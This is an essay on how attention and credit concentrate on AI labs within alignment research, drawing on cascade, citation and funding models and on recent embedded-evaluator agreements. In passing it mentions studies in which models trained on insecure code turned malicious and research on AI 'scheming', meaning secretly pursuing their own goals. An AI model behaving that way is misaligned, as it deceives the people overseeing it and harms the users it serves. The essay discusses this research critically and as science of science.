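It is unclear how much credit the older researchers lost, because Saphra and Wiegreffe support their complaint with individual examples and social media posts and did not measure citations. The misplaced credit also did not always go to labs. Meng and colleagues worked mainly at universities. In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, an academic who helped found the 2018 workshop, complained that a paper ignored five years of related research, and its lead authors were also outside the labs. The divide was largely between two communities, although Anthropic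 was the most prominent member of one of them.

### Findings that stay private

A researcher who keeps a finding secret gets no public credit for it. Some alignment researchers have chosen to give up that credit. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default, because it feared that publishing them could help others build dangerous AI sooner. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some people made the same argument against publishing interpretability research.

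MIRI may not have given up much credit by keeping research private, since it reported in 2020 that its main line of private research had largely failed, but outsiders cannot judge that work without seeing it. If another group published a result that MIRI already had, MIRI would have to reveal its own version to claim priority, and many readers would still credit the group that published first.

At the labs, the obstacle is usually company review. The news site Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, reports that from around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind became stricter about what staff could publish as they began to commercialise their models. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for anything unflattering, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to pass review.

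Delays like these make labs more likely to lose priority, because an outside group can publish first while a lab's paper is waiting for approval. This mainly hurts the individual researcher. The company can still use an unpublished finding, and colleagues who know about it can recommend the researcher for another job, but nobody outside can cite it. How much the researcher loses may also depend on the finding. Another former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

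Researchers can also lose credit when they publish informally or release only part of their work. Conjecture shared its results on sparse autoencoders but kept the code private, so others had to rewrite it before they could build on the method. Some later authors cite the report as a 2022 work and others as a 2023 one. The preprint of the paper that followed lists Hoagy Cunningham first, but the conference page lists Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), so a citation count that treats the two versions as separate papers would split the paper's citations between them.

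## How can accumulated attention look like agreement on the evidence?

When most researchers in a field work on the same approach, a newcomer will probably assume that they weighed the evidence and found that approach the best. Sometimes they did, and when many people separately examine the evidence and reach the same conclusion, which is called convergence on evidence, their agreement is a strong reason to believe it. But people can also agree because they copied each other, read the same few papers, or work for employers who prefer the same methods. This kind of agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments, and it can be hard to tell the two apart.

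### A hundred people and two signals

In an information cascade, people who choose in sequence copy earlier choices, so their own choices stop adding information. This can happen even when everyone reasons correctly and nobody cares about fitting in, as *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently showed.

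Banerjee gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. They all start out thinking there is a 51 percent chance that restaurant A is the better one. Each also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour restaurant B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes in. The second person infers that the first person's tip favoured A. That cancels out their own tip, so they fall back on the starting odds and choose A as well. The third person learns nothing from the second person's choice, because the second would have chosen A whatever their tip. Everyone who follows is in the same position, so they all choose A, although the tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

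The same thing can happen with research. Suppose researchers choose one after another between two approaches, with no initial reason to prefer either. Each researcher has privately run a small test that points to the better approach 70 percent of the time. They can see what earlier researchers chose, but not those researchers' test results. If the evidence from the earlier choices and their own test is evenly balanced, they follow their own test.

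The first researcher follows their own test, and so does the second, because a contrary result only balances the first one. If the first two choose the same approach, the third knows that both tests favoured it and copies them, even if their own test points the other way. The fourth sees three people in agreement, but the third choice added no information, so the fourth is in the same position as the third and copies too. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the third researcher is in the same position as the first. Copying therefore starts as soon as one approach leads by two.

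For each pair of researchers, the chance that both tests are right is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. In the remaining 42 percent of cases, they disagree and the process starts again. The chance that the cascade settles on the worse approach is therefore 0.09/0.58, or about 16 percent. By the time ten people have chosen, the chance that a cascade has begun is about 99 percent. If a hundred researchers then agree, their agreement provides only as much evidence as two tests. Had they pooled all hundred results and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than one time in 10,000.

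The result depends on the rule for ties. In the version by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people with evenly balanced information toss a coin. The second person may then copy the first by chance, so the third can't tell whether their two choices are based on two tests or one. With the same 70 percent tests, the group is wrong about 25 percent of the time.

Small differences in expertise can make a group wrong more often. Suppose the first researcher's test is right 71 percent of the time, everyone else's is right 70 percent, and they all know this. The second researcher should defer to the first, and so should everyone after them, so the whole group is wrong 29 percent of the time. If the first researcher's test is right only 69 percent of the time, the second follows their own test, and the group is wrong only about 20 percent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues call better-informed people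 like the first researcher "fashion leaders". A lab could play this role if other researchers believed that its staff knew slightly more because they had seen unreleased models. Each person would be right to defer, but the group would lose the information that everyone else had. Bikhchandani and colleagues' model exaggerates this effect, and they concede that one person is seldom so decisive.

In the Pólya urn, early leads grew because each choice was random, with odds set by past choices. In a cascade, people reason well from what they can see, but they see earlier choices without the reasons behind them. The best objection to applying this model to science is that researchers usually publish their reasons. If everyone could see the earlier test results, people would eventually correct wrong choices. Cascades are therefore more likely when researchers choose a topic, a job to apply for or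 a paper to cite than when they judge an experiment they have read closely. Banerjee lists academics choosing a "hot" topic as a possible case.

Cascades are also fragile. No matter how many people have joined one, a single new public result about as informative as one private test can make people use their own tests again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the chance of ending up in the correct cascade for a group of 1,000 people whose private information is right 75 percent of the time. The chance is 81 percent with no public results, 86 percent with an average of one, and 98 percent with an average of ten.

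### Twenty experts who count as two

Researchers who never see each other's choices can still make the same mistake, for instance because they had the same teacher or used the same data. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

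Suppose *n* equally good experts estimate some quantity, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they all make the same error. If each expert's error has variance σ², the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* independent experts has an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

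*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Experts who agree | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Twenty experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones, and adding more experts of the same kind would never bring the total above two. A twenty-first would raise it from 1.905 to 1.909. Adding an equally good expert whose errors were unrelated to the others' would instead raise it to 2.9, if readers gave that person's opinion the extra weight it deserved.

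Here ρ is the correlation between experts' errors, not their opinions. Experts who are all correct will agree even if their errors are independent, so nobody can work out ρ from a field's agreement alone. There seems to be no estimate of ρ for alignment researchers.

### How citations turned a guess into a fact

Citations can make a claim look better supported than it is. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein best known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages them. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

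Four heavily cited papers had experimental data supporting the claim, and all four came from the same laboratory. Six others had data that weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients between them. Twenty-eight of those patients had no affected muscle fibres, and the other seven had five or fewer, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

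Attention depended on a paper's conclusion rather than on who had written it, so this was not a Matthew effect. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones. Its researchers cited other experimental papers on the protein 104 times but never cited the data in one of their own inconvenient papers.

Review articles then spread the claim. Greenberg counted more than 220,000 supportive citation paths, which are chains of citations leading from one paper to another. About 95 percent passed through four reviews by one research group, none of which contained new data. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while critical citations reached only 21. Other authors left out the critical papers even though nobody had refuted them.

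Some authors also misreported what earlier papers had said. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it as evidence that the deposits come before other damage. In another case, researchers looked for a related protein in five patients and found none in three and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirmation. Greenberg also obtained nine successful grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health and found biased citation or invented facts in eight.

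To see how much the missing citations mattered, Greenberg simulated a literature in which authors who cited the supportive data also cited the critical data then available. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the field's authorities. The study covers a single claim, so it doesn't show how often this happens, and it doesn't test whether the claim was true. Greenberg calls the case only "possibly" an information cascade, because many authors may not have known that the critical papers existed. He also doubts that such beliefs in medicine are as fragile as cascade theory implies, since some claims survive after other researchers contradict them.

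Nobody seems to have mapped a claim in alignment research this way. But the field's tutorials and reading lists are something like those influential reviews. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that some of these tutorials and lists began the history of interpretability in 2021 or 2022.

### Dropping a good idea too early

Seeing everyone's evidence does not always help. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman describes four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent, and each works on the treatment they think is better. Work on the familiar treatment reveals nothing about the new one.

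Suppose the new treatment is better, but each experiment has a 40 percent chance of giving a misleading result. The two optimists who test it have a 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, chance of both getting misleading results. If they do, and everyone shares their results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate of the chance that the new treatment is better falls from 66 to 46 percent. All four return to the familiar treatment, and nobody collects the data that would have corrected the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their estimate would have been 56 percent, and they would have tried the new treatment again.

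When Zollman simulated larger groups, those in which people saw only their neighbours' results were more likely to find the better option than those in which everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer. Groups with one member whose results everyone saw fell in between. Among small groups, the number of connections predicted mistakes much better than the presence of a central person did. In this model, having one lab that everyone reads is therefore less risky than having everyone read everyone else's work.

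Researchers studying stomach ulcers dropped a good idea too early. Several had seen bacteria in stomachs by 1900, and for decades a bacterial cause was a serious rival to excess acid. Then in 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and reported no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers gave up on the idea for the next 20 years. It was sensible to trust such a careful study, but too few people kept looking. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later established that this bacterium causes most ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

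The main objection is that the effect in Zollman's model appears only in a narrow range of conditions. Zollman had given the two options almost identical success rates, 50 and 50.1 percent. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with different settings for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). When the better option succeeded 51 percent of the time, a group of ten who saw only their neighbours' results did less than two percentage points better than one whose members all saw each other's results. At 52.5 percent and above, there was no difference.

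Larger groups also gained little from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better option 99.12 percent of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. The sparsely connected group always found it, but needed 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when the question is hard, meaning few researchers, little data and little difference between the options. Even then, they prefer other remedies, such as researchers who stubbornly keep testing an unpopular idea, or stricter standards for the evidence a field needs to settle a question.

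They do accept a broader finding from Zollman's later work, that a field needs its members to disagree for a while before they settle. This held in all the models they discuss. It is less clear how long the disagreement should last, and *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that whatever prolongs it can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

Before 2020, alignment research had few researchers, and its theoretical questions produced little data that could settle a dispute. If most people leave an approach under those conditions, it will produce few results, and others may take the lack of results as further evidence that it was a bad idea. Sharing results quickly does less harm in experimental work on today's models.

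### Funding people who already agree

A funder can change what a field believes without changing anyone's mind. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) give the example of drugs that doctors once prescribed to prevent heart attacks by suppressing irregular heartbeats. A large trial in the late 1980s found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

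Cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's cautious group at Harvard measured whether patients died, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the irregular heartbeats stopped, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded researchers who used the second method. Those researchers could then publish a great deal, write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels, until their method became standard. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

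Holman and Bruner argue that the companies gave more resources to people whose honest methods already suited them, and did not need to corrupt anyone. Morganroth held the same views before and after receiving the money, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

To check that this would be enough, they simulated 20 researchers comparing a drug with no treatment, when no treatment was the better choice. The researchers used different methods, some of which made the drug look better than it was. Occasionally one left, and a newcomer took over the methods of an existing researcher, most often a productive one. A company then paid for extra experiments by anyone whose method made the drug look good enough. The money didn't change how the researchers reasoned, but it made the group less likely to reach the right answer, and more money made this worse.

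In Holman and Bruner's model, an independent funder that supported the most productive researchers did further damage, because some of them were productive as a result of company money. The funder improved matters only when it ignored experiments that the company had paid for. This is a form of cumulative advantage in which one early grant brings another and they all favour the same method. But Holman and Bruner assumed that the company wanted the wrong answer. If a funder happens to prefer the better method, the same process should spread that method.

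### Did alignment researchers converge on evidence?

The turn to prosaic alignment can look like convergence on evidence or like a field following its most prominent members.

The case for convergence begins with the success of language models. In the 2010s, alignment researchers had to guess what kind of AI system they should prepare for, so they had good reason to look for theories that would hold for any intelligent agent. By the end of 2022 anyone could talk to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had built with ordinary machine-learning methods, so sceptics could see what it could do without trusting a lab's account. Thousands of people changed their minds because of this same event, so their opinions were not independent and each extra one added less evidence, but the event itself was still strong evidence.

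Training with human feedback also worked. In 2017 researchers used it to train simulated robots and game-playing agents. Five years later the InstructGPT paper reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Companies then relied on the method in products with millions of users, where a failure would have been hard to hide.

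Most importantly, experiments became possible, so researchers could prove each other wrong. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in unrelated conversations. This was unwelcome news for anyone who thought current methods were safe, but the labs studied it. In the cascade model, a steady supply of public results like this one eventually brings a group to the right answer.

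The history of the older approach also fits this reading. In 2020, before the boom in language models, people at MIRI who had wanted its main line of private research to succeed admitted that it had largely failed.

This evidence strongly supports the claims that today's models are worth studying and that human feedback makes them more useful and better behaved. It is much weaker evidence that the same methods will still work on systems far more capable than their supervisors, because nobody can run that experiment yet. It also doesn't show that theory is a waste of time. One programme's failure is little evidence against others, and Wentworth complained that researchers had moved to problems they could make progress on, which is compatible with every success described above. Someone who sees most of the field doing prosaic work could easily conclude that researchers have settled all these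 claims, but the experiments bear mainly on the first two.

### Which parts of the agreement may be copied?

Copying is most likely to have shaped opinion on the questions that experiments can't yet answer, since people have little besides each other's views to rely on. Alignment researchers also have unusually many chances to influence one another. Transformer describes the field as concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners.

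MATS fellows who become mentors may pass on the methods they learned, like the newcomers in Holman and Bruner's simulation. A lab has good reasons to hire people whose methods work on its own models, and those people then have the computing power to publish more and the standing to train others. Theorists can become a smaller share of the field this way without anyone giving up a belief in theory. The comparison with the drug companies is imperfect, because a lab also benefits if its models behave as intended. Its interests are more likely to mislead the field on questions such as whether current methods are good enough to justify building the next model.

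David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the most advanced models. Transformer reports that some company employees have little more access than academics, but the impression persists. If people join these companies partly because they see others joining, each new hire strengthens an impression that may be out of date.

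Organisations outside the labs are not fully independent of them either. The founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. When such an organisation agrees with a lab, its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from a group with no shared history. But people also leave labs because they disagree with them, so where someone used to work doesn't reliably show what they think.

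A small group of donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, pays for much of the research and training outside the labs. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to the publication Transformer, which it also funds. These donors don't profit from a particular method, but if one of them misjudges which research is promising, many organisations will share the mistake.

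Many prominent researchers say that Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, helped persuade them to enter the field. This shared reading could explain why they worry about the same dangers. It does not explain the turn to prosaic alignment well, because Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, which took a theoretical approach. Researchers who started with his writing and then moved to experiments on language models departed from what they had read, which is some evidence that they were responding to events.

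Some researchers have raised a similar worry about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. In a paper quoted by Transformer, they warn that a small set of overlapping authors from one tight-knit community wrote most of the studies reporting such behaviour. They compare this group to the scientists who, 50 years ago, read too much into the signs that apes had learned to make. The critics take the danger seriously and want stronger evidence for it. If the same people wrote most of the papers on scheming, the number of papers is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

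However, alignment researchers still disagree openly about basic questions, including whether the turn to prosaic work was a mistake. They publish their reasons at length on forums where anyone can reply. A complete cascade would leave little sign of such disagreement, so copying more likely enlarged the majority than created it.

### Why did interpretability become popular?

Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". On this account, researchers took up the subject because a prominent lab and its allies favoured it, so the number of people working on it is little evidence of whether it will make AI safer.

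The grants and students that came with the "mechanistic" label could have had the same effect even on people with no particular opinion of Anthropic. Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention "free pizza."

Defenders can answer that researchers were also responding to results. Even Saphra and Wiegreffe say that Anthropic's work on induction heads went beyond earlier research on language models. Conjecture tried sparse autoencoders before Anthropic published on them, and OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, later used them to study emergent misalignment.

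These replies show that interpretability has produced real findings, but not that it deserved so large a share of the field's researchers, which is closer to what Hendrycks disputes. Both sides could also be partly right about the cause. Anthropic's leaders may have had good reasons for their enthusiasm, and many of the people who followed them may not have examined those reasons.

Transformer also reports that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. If it did so because the results disappointed its own researchers, that is new evidence from people who had tried the methods, and it suggests that the field can change course. But cascades can also collapse quickly, and other groups can copy a famous lab's retreat as easily as its enthusiasm. If they now leave the subject, that will be informative only to the extent that they base the decision on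 their own results.

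## Is it good for the field when attention concentrates on the labs?

Some concentration is probably useful, since nobody can read everything and the labs can run experiments that outsiders can't. But it also leaves good outside work unread and gives the labs too much influence over what the field studies.

### What a well-known name does for readers

Merton thought the Matthew effect was bad for young scientists' careers but possibly good for science as a whole. Other researchers can't use a finding until they notice it, and most papers attract little notice. In a survey he cited, about half of the reports in psychology's core journals reached 1 percent of psychologists or fewer within a couple of months, and hardly any reached more than 7 percent. If researchers read an important result early because its author is famous, everyone who builds on it benefits, even if the author gets too much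 credit.

Merton also suggested that one report by an eminent scientist might be as visible as several independent reports of the same discovery by unknown scientists. Eminent people can draw scattered ideas together too. Many of Freud's ideas had occurred to other people, but it took Freud to make psychologists pay attention to them.

Sparse autoencoders may be an example from alignment. If Anthropic's name helped draw so much attention to its study, the name also helped spread a method that outsiders had been developing.

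Merton's defence also relies on eminent scientists being selective about what they publish. Many laureates threw away papers that fell short of their own standards. The biologist Seymour Benzer stopped writing so many papers after a colleague, Max Delbrück, complained in a letter to Benzer's wife. Readers who choose papers by author benefit from this selection. The argument is weaker for a company, which may discard weak papers but may also hold back a strong one because it is embarrassing or would help a competitor.

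Merton knew that concentrated attention could do harm. The French Academy took 13 years to publish Fourier's classic paper on heat. Mendel was so disappointed by the response to his work on heredity that he refused to publish his later results. A field that overlooks a paper can therefore lose its author's future work too.

### Is the extra credit deserved?

In *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science* (2006), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that the effect allocates credit fairly. In his view, credit should match a contribution's value to society, and a famous scientist's result is worth more because the scientist's record gives people good reason to trust it.

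Suppose a lab and an unknown author each publish a report on a training method meant to make models safer. Based on the authors' track records, readers give the lab's report an 80 percent chance of being right and the unknown author's a 40 percent chance. Assuming both methods would be equally useful if they worked, the lab's report has twice the expected value and earns twice the credit.

This is reasonable only if the lab's reports are in fact twice as likely to be right, and it works best before anyone has checked the results. Once other groups have confirmed that both methods work, the authors' track records no longer help readers judge them, though the lab's method may have done more good by then because people adopted it sooner.

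Credit also affects which problems people choose. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that researchers who want credit may divide up the work better than researchers who care only about the truth. Suppose 100 researchers choose between an approach with a 60 percent chance of success and one with a 20 percent chance, and these chances stay the same as long as a few people work on each. If everyone picks the more promising approach, the field loses the 20 percent chance that the other would succeed.

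Now suppose each researcher wants the credit, and everyone working on a successful approach has an equal chance of getting it. If all 100 work on the first approach, each has a 0.6 percent chance, and the first few to switch to the second would have a much better one. Researchers keep switching until 75 are on the first approach and 25 on the second, when everyone has a 0.8 percent chance. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works rises from 60 to 68 percent.

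Concentrated credit might even encourage variety, because an outsider who expects a lab to get most of the credit on a popular subject has a reason to work on something else. But this depends on readers noticing when the less popular approach succeeds. If they missed half of its successes, only about 14 of the 100 researchers would choose it. Outsiders who want a job at a lab also have a reason to pick the subjects it already works on. An abandoned approach could stay neglected for a long time because, as in Zollman's simulations, the field stops collecting evidence about it.

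### Are the stars competent or lucky?

Strevens assumes that a record of success makes a scientist's next discovery more credible. In *Academic superstars*, Heesen (2016) questions this with a model in which researchers become stars if all their experiments succeed.

Suppose 1,000 researchers run five experiments each. Fifty researchers are very good, and their experiments work 80 percent of the time. The other 950 are average, and theirs work half the time. If researchers become stars when all five of their experiments work, about 16 of the very good researchers and 30 of the average ones will become stars. A very good researcher is about ten times as likely as an average one to become a star, yet nearly two-thirds of the stars are average.

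Another five experiments each would be enough to distinguish most of the very good stars from the average ones. About five of the 16 very good stars would succeed every time again, but only one of the 30 average ones would. Heesen replies that other researchers have to judge the later work too, and the Matthew effect leads them to overrate work by people who are already stars, so a lucky star can keep a good reputation with average work.

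Heesen concludes that nobody can tell whether most stars are competent or lucky, so nobody can show that concentrating attention on them is beneficial. This conclusion seems too strong for work that people can test themselves or judge without seeing the author's name. It is more convincing for proposals about AI systems that don't exist yet.

If readers can't tell the two kinds of star apart, they lose most of the benefit of following stars. Funders then can't rely on fame to find capable people, and researchers can't rely on it to decide whom to trust outside their own specialty. Stars might still help a field agree on what to work on, as long as people believe in them. Heesen compares this to a "noble lie", but doubts anyone has shown that science needs it. In communities of up to a hundred or so, people can learn directly whom to trust. Alignment as a whole is now larger than that, though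 some of its specialties may not be.

Another of Heesen's results favours the labs. Heesen assumes that readers prefer a paper that is at least as good as another in every respect and better in at least one, and that they can read only a limited amount. Under these assumptions, small differences in quality produce very large differences in readership in a large community with papers at every level of quality.

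For example, suppose papers differ only in how many times each of two experiments was run. Each extra run of both experiments at least doubles the average number of readers, so a paper with six runs of each would have at least 32 times as many readers, on average, as a paper with one. A lab that can afford more experiments could therefore attract far more attention without any favouritism. Heesen warns that studies can miss this if they assume that attention rises in proportion to quality. However, the model relies on the generous assumption that readers know how much evidence a paper contains before they read it.

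A lab's record may also be a better guide to future work than a person's. Heesen defines a competent star as one whose good past work predicts good future work. A lab that keeps its computers, staff and models can meet that definition even if its first success was due to luck.

### Work that only the labs can do

Resources can make researchers look more talented than they are. In 2022 Sam Zhang and colleagues used data on nearly 79,000 American academics to study why those at prestigious universities publish more. They found that the main reason was that these academics had more funded graduate students and postdocs in their research groups. The number of papers academics wrote without group members rose little with their university's prestige.

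The study measured output, not quality, and it did not cover companies. But if something similar is true of the labs, a lab's name is better evidence of the resources behind a paper than of its authors' ability, and outsiders could do much more with extra staff and computing power.

The opposing view is that talented people do better together. Merton reported that six universities trained 22 percent of American PhDs in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 percent of the PhDs who went on to win Nobel Prizes. These universities may have taught their students better or attracted better ones. Either way, a funder could not easily reproduce their success elsewhere, which Merton saw as an obstacle to building new centres of excellence.

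Labs also have information that nobody else can get. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* lists usage records, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results. A paper that uses this information can report findings that no outsider could reach, so it may deserve more attention than an equally careful study of a small public model.

Outsiders can't properly check a paper that relies on a lab's exclusive access, which weakens Strevens's case for giving it extra credit. Exclusive access makes a lab's correct findings more valuable, but it also makes its mistakes harder to catch.

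### How far have the labs let outsiders in?

Outside evaluators, who test models and examine companies' safety practices, have had some access. For a 2025 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key staff. But evaluators often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while a company is still using it internally. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

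In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

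A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes Apollo's terms.

| Evaluator | Company and length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
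| METR | Anthropic, no end date announced | "Employee-like" | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo | OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
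| Transluce | OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, selected internal tests and transcripts | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

All three evaluators can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI and will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce says its position is not comparable to an employee's.

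Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

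The first major report from inside Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, shows the uses and limits of such access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

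Without inside access, outsiders would not have learned how close the estimate was. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the strength of its reputation, though this is better than relying on the company alone.

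The labs have also given access to groups that were already well known. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes several earlier projects with OpenAI. A company has good reason to share sensitive information with people it has worked with before, but this is also an example of cumulative advantage. The agreements cover checks on the companies' models and safety practices, so they do little for an unknown researcher who has an original idea and needs an unreleased model to test it.

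### What goes unstudied and unread

The labs neglect some important subjects. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes problems that arise once people are using AI, such as misinformation, persuasion, and errors in medical or financial settings. Only 4 percent of the labs' papers covered them. Many of these problems fall outside alignment in the narrow sense, but researchers who take their agenda from the labs could easily overlook them.

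The universities did little better, at 6 percent, so the labs' priorities can't be the whole explanation. One reason may be that university researchers lack the data. They do cover ethics and bias, which the companies have largely left to them. A defender of the labs could call this a sensible division of labour, like the one in Kitcher's argument, but it works only if people read what the universities publish.

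Commercial interests can also bias research on the subjects that labs do cover. A company has little reason to publicise a finding that could put off customers or attract regulators. Labs sometimes publish unwelcome results, as they did on emergent misalignment, so a commercial interest is no reason to dismiss their work. But readers can't tell how many other results the labs have withheld. This matters more as the field relies more on lab papers, because a skewed selection can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate.

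A defender of concentration can argue that most of outsiders' unread papers are not very good, and that someone with time for ten papers should choose the ten most likely to be useful. This is sound advice for any one reader, but if everyone follows it, the same few papers get thousands of readers and nobody finds the good ones among the rest. One more reader adds little to what the field knows about a famous paper, but the first careful reader of an obscure one might discover something that everyone else can use. That reader does all the work of searching and gets only a small part of the benefit, so the field may have to pay people to do it.

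## How could one test whether attention in alignment was earned?

The labs' work may get more attention because lab researchers are better, because their resources make the research better, or because readers respond to a famous name. These explanations predict different things in at least some situations:

| Observation | Better work | More resources | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to an author's old papers after the author joins a lab | No change from their earlier course | No change, because new resources can't improve a finished paper | They rise |
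| Ratings with affiliations hidden | Lab papers keep their lead | Lab papers keep their lead, because the larger experiments are still in them | The lead shrinks |
| Attention after another group fails to replicate a result | Falls as much as for an outsider's paper | Falls as much, but perhaps later, because few groups can afford to repeat the experiment | Falls less than for an outsider's paper |
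| Attention to equally good work from outside | About the same | About the same, though few outsiders can produce such work | Lower |

All three explanations could be partly right, so a test should estimate how much each contributes. Ability and resources are hard to separate because both make papers better. A funder could separate them by randomly choosing which qualified outsiders get extra computing power or access to an unreleased model. If the recipients' papers then matched the labs' in blind ratings, ability would explain little of the gap.

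### Do old papers gain citations when their author joins a lab?

Azoulay and colleagues' study of Howard Hughes investigators tracked citations to papers the scientists wrote before their appointment, and the team has published its data and code. Researchers could do the same for people who join AI labs. Hoagy Cunningham, for example, led one of the first papers on sparse autoencoders as an outsider and later joined Anthropic. If Anthropic's name attracts citations, that paper should have gained extra citations after the move, although its content stayed the same.

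Suppose a study takes 60 researchers who joined labs and five papers that each wrote before joining. It matches each of the 300 papers with one by an author who did not join a lab. Like Azoulay and colleagues, it matches papers on their past citations and excludes citations by any of a paper's authors. Azoulay and colleagues also required matched papers to be from the same journal, but many alignment papers are not published in journals, so this study uses topic and early forum attention instead.

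The study then compares how many citations the two papers in each pair receive over the next two years. A few papers get far more citations than the rest, so it is better to compare logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. (Adding one to every count avoids taking the logarithm of zero.)

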